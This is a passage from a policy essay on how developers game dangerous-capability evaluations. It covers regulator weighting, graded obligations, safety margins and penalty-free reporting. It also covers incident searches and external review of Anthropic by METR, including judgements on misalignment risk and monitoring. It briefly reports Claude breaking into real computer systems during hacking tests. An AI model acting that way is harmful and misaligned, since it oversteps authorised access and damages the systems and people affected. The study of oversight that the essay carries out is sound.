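The first term is the error from ignoring some of the real information in the score, and the second is the error from gaming. With a weight of 1, the total error is 1, which is no better than ignoring the score. A regulator who keeps recalibrating until the weight stops changing ends up with a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29.

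A weight of 0.59 is hard to maintain. Developers game the score less at that weight, so the score looks better in the new data, and a regulator who follows those data will raise the weight to 0.74 and lose the benefit of the lower weight. Anthropic's decision to rely on reasoned assessments instead of fixed tests also puts less weight on any one score, but Anthropic controls much of the other evidence as well. Giving a score less weight helps only if the remaining evidence is harder to influence.

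Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) show in *Test Design under Falsification* that some falsification can be useful. Their best test sets a stricter standard than the regulator wants, and those who meet the regulator's actual standard falsify their results to pass. Moving the cut-off from 50 to 40 in the worked model had the same effect, and the safeguards applied to the right models even though some scores were wrong.

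The design also gives some cases that fall short a chance of approval, to reduce the incentive to falsify. This is not worthwhile with the worked model's numbers, because exempting a random fifth of the dangerous models would only reduce the points a developer is willing to hide from ten to about nine. The stricter standard is more useful for AI, but it makes falsification routine at companies with safe models. The same staff might then find it easier to falsify scores when their next model is dangerous.

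### Smaller steps and wider margins

If obligations increase gradually with a score, a developer has less to gain from changing its score slightly. Gujarat's pollution regulator used a rough version of this approach. Its responses ranged from a warning letter to cutting off a plant's electricity, and it reserved the harshest for readings far above the limit. When reports became more accurate, the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution most, which is what graded penalties should encourage.

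The same penalties had not prevented false reports earlier. Auditors still reported a cluster of readings just under the limit, because even a mild penalty was worth avoiding when a favourable report cost so little. Graded obligations therefore seem to work better alongside independent testing than as a substitute for it.

Obligations can also burden some companies far more than others. Painter mentions developers that reached the frontier with fewer than 30 staff. To meet a strict requirement, one of them might have to halt its research and put everyone on security. A lighter rule for small companies would help, but it creates another threshold to stay below. Cheaper safeguards avoid that problem. In the worked model, cutting the cost of an obligation to a quarter halves the number of points a developer will hide, and the public loses nothing if the cheaper safeguard works equally well.

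A safety margin allows for random measurement error, which a gradual schedule doesn't remove. Suppose a model's scores on repeated tests have a standard deviation of five points. With a cut-off of 50, a model whose true score is 50 has an even chance of not triggering the obligation. Lowering the cut-off to 42 reduces that chance to about 5%, but half the models whose true score is 42 would then trigger the obligation unnecessarily. Allowing for gaming would require a larger margin.

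The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to include a safety margin, partly to account for under-elicitation. It largely leaves the size of the margin to each company, which may benefit from a narrow one.

### Findings without penalties

Another approach is to let a company report a dangerous capability without suffering for it. Karnofsky defended Anthropic's 2026 revision this way, arguing that people judge evidence more honestly when an unwelcome answer doesn't threaten the company. Aviation uses a similar approach. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others in aviation since 1976, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

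Leicht makes the opposite argument in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. Each time an alarming test result leads to nothing, people get more used to ignoring the next one. If a company publishes a frightening score, releases the model anyway, and no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can say the evaluators were wrong last time. The results may have been meant as an early warning about future models, but few people will remember that.

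Leicht wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits, so not every worrying result would stop a release. He also wants each evaluation to make clear whether the concern is about the current model or the direction of progress. People could then check later who had raised a false alarm. The recommendation doesn't have to come from the testers, who are often reluctant to go beyond describing what they found.

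The Gujarat experiment supports parts of both arguments. Before the reform, the regulator considered the audits too unreliable to use for enforcement and hardly reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to end the audits, arguing that nobody followed them up. Auditors still falsified their readings, so having few consequences wasn't enough to make the audits honest. The reform kept the penalties for polluting plants but stopped auditors from losing business when they reported pollution.

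The most important safeguard seems to be having the test run by someone who doesn't bear the consequences of the result. With outside testers, a regulator can keep a serious obligation for the developer and still expect fairly honest testing, which is much harder when the developer tests its own model.

As a compromise, regulators could give developers extra time to comply if they promptly report crossing a threshold, and impose a large fine on those that knowingly hide it. If early declaration halved the cost of the obligation, developers in the worked model would hide at most seven points instead of ten, even before counting the fine. But the extra time would leave dangerous models without full safeguards for longer, so this approach suits reports and security projects better than protections against imminent misuse.

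### Learning from incidents and use

Regulators can also use what happens after testing to re-estimate what scores mean. Painter suggests that records of use and incident reports could trigger obligations once test tasks become too easy. These records are closer to real harm than a benchmark is, but the number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks for them.

In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review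 the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

The first count was therefore a quarter too low, although there is no sign that this was deliberate. The prospect of an outside review improved the data before the reviewers had read any of it. But incident counts can lose their meaning in the same way as test scores, because a company would have less reason to search another 481 million transcripts if each incident brought a penalty.

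Surveys of how staff use a model are weaker still. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used one to argue that the model was far from automating research. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

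Laboratory trials are the best source for recalibration, but they are slow, so people will be tempted to rely on old results for too long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A trial with mid-2025 models would then no longer count as reassurance about much stronger ones. This helps only if the cautious assumption applies until a new result arrives, because otherwise a developer could gain from letting a finding expire.

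### What the rules require so far

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to use any. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, argues that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's framework for complying with the law contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

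Companies that sign the EU's Code go further by agreeing to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a search finds nobody suitable. The company still chooses the evaluator. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, which could serve the same purpose as Gujarat's rechecks if it did so often and with little warning.

Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller system with four levels of assurance. They think the best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and they want the leading companies to reach the next one soon. There, auditors would see more private information and rely less on what the company says. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

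Several of their proposals resemble the Gujarat reform. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from those who did poor work. They also call for new ways of paying auditors and waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and auditing. The field is small, and contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives incident reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI companies. This is the kind of conflict of interest Leicht warns about, though it doesn't make their proposals wrong.

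Legislation may soon cover much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed a White House accord have already pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but companies can abandon a pledge more easily than a legal requirement.

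### Outside review at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most developed example of outside review so far. It grew out of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For an early one, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, and both organisations revised their documents during the process. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with four companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

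The October 2026 review is a good test of what a reader with little access can add. Anthropic had concluded that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

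This difference matters because models keep getting more capable. A risk that is low because of good safeguards may stay low for the next model, but one that is low only because the model can't do much harm can rise with the next release. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Equally expert readers of the public version could not have discovered this.

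Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review couldn't identify anything its writers had missed or omitted. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and the harshness of the published criticism is some evidence that it wasn't using the veto to protect its reputation. Still, even an unused veto can influence reviewers who want to be invited back.

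| METR review of Anthropic | What METR saw | Conclusion about the risk | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | The report and some private material | Very low, but the report didn't establish this | METR published its original and updated reviews |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report only | Probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
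| Automated research, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Low, but the models might have crossed Anthropic's threshold | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the accompanying assessment |

All three times, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk but found serious fault with the supporting argument or a related judgement. The risk may have been low. But nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that it was high, which would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

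More access allowed METR to question the declaration itself in November, but it also meant that METR saw more material it couldn't publish. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to rivals. METR could at least disclose that the redactions had removed evidence important to its conclusions. A regulator with the right to read the full version could check whether the missing evidence supported those conclusions.

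In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, equipment and access much like its own staff's. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound. An evaluator inside the company can also see when testers stopped and what they left out, which is the best protection against weak elicitation.

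The METR staff who spent the autumn at Anthropic worked from records and interviews. Brinsa notes that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. They could therefore examine Anthropic's measurements but not repeat them. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny, and Anthropic was producing new models every few months.

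Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

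METR compares well with the Gujarat reform on pay, since it took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. But Anthropic chose METR, no second team repeats METR's work, and nobody rewards METR for accuracy. Gujarat's auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, even though they kept the same friends, so assignment and rechecking may deserve more attention than social ties. Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw access, which it would be most tempted to do after an unwelcome finding. A legal right of access would remove that temptation.

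Embedded evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. A company might dismiss a safety researcher for breaking its confidentiality rules, and the researcher might reply that talking to the evaluators was part of the job.

Outsiders might be unable to tell who was right. Either way, colleagues unsure what they could share with an evaluator would have a strong reason to share less. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to public authorities or within their company, but it doesn't cover conversations with a private evaluator. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, which records and staff the evaluators may consult. They could also give evaluators direct access to test logs, so that less depends on what any one employee is willing to say.
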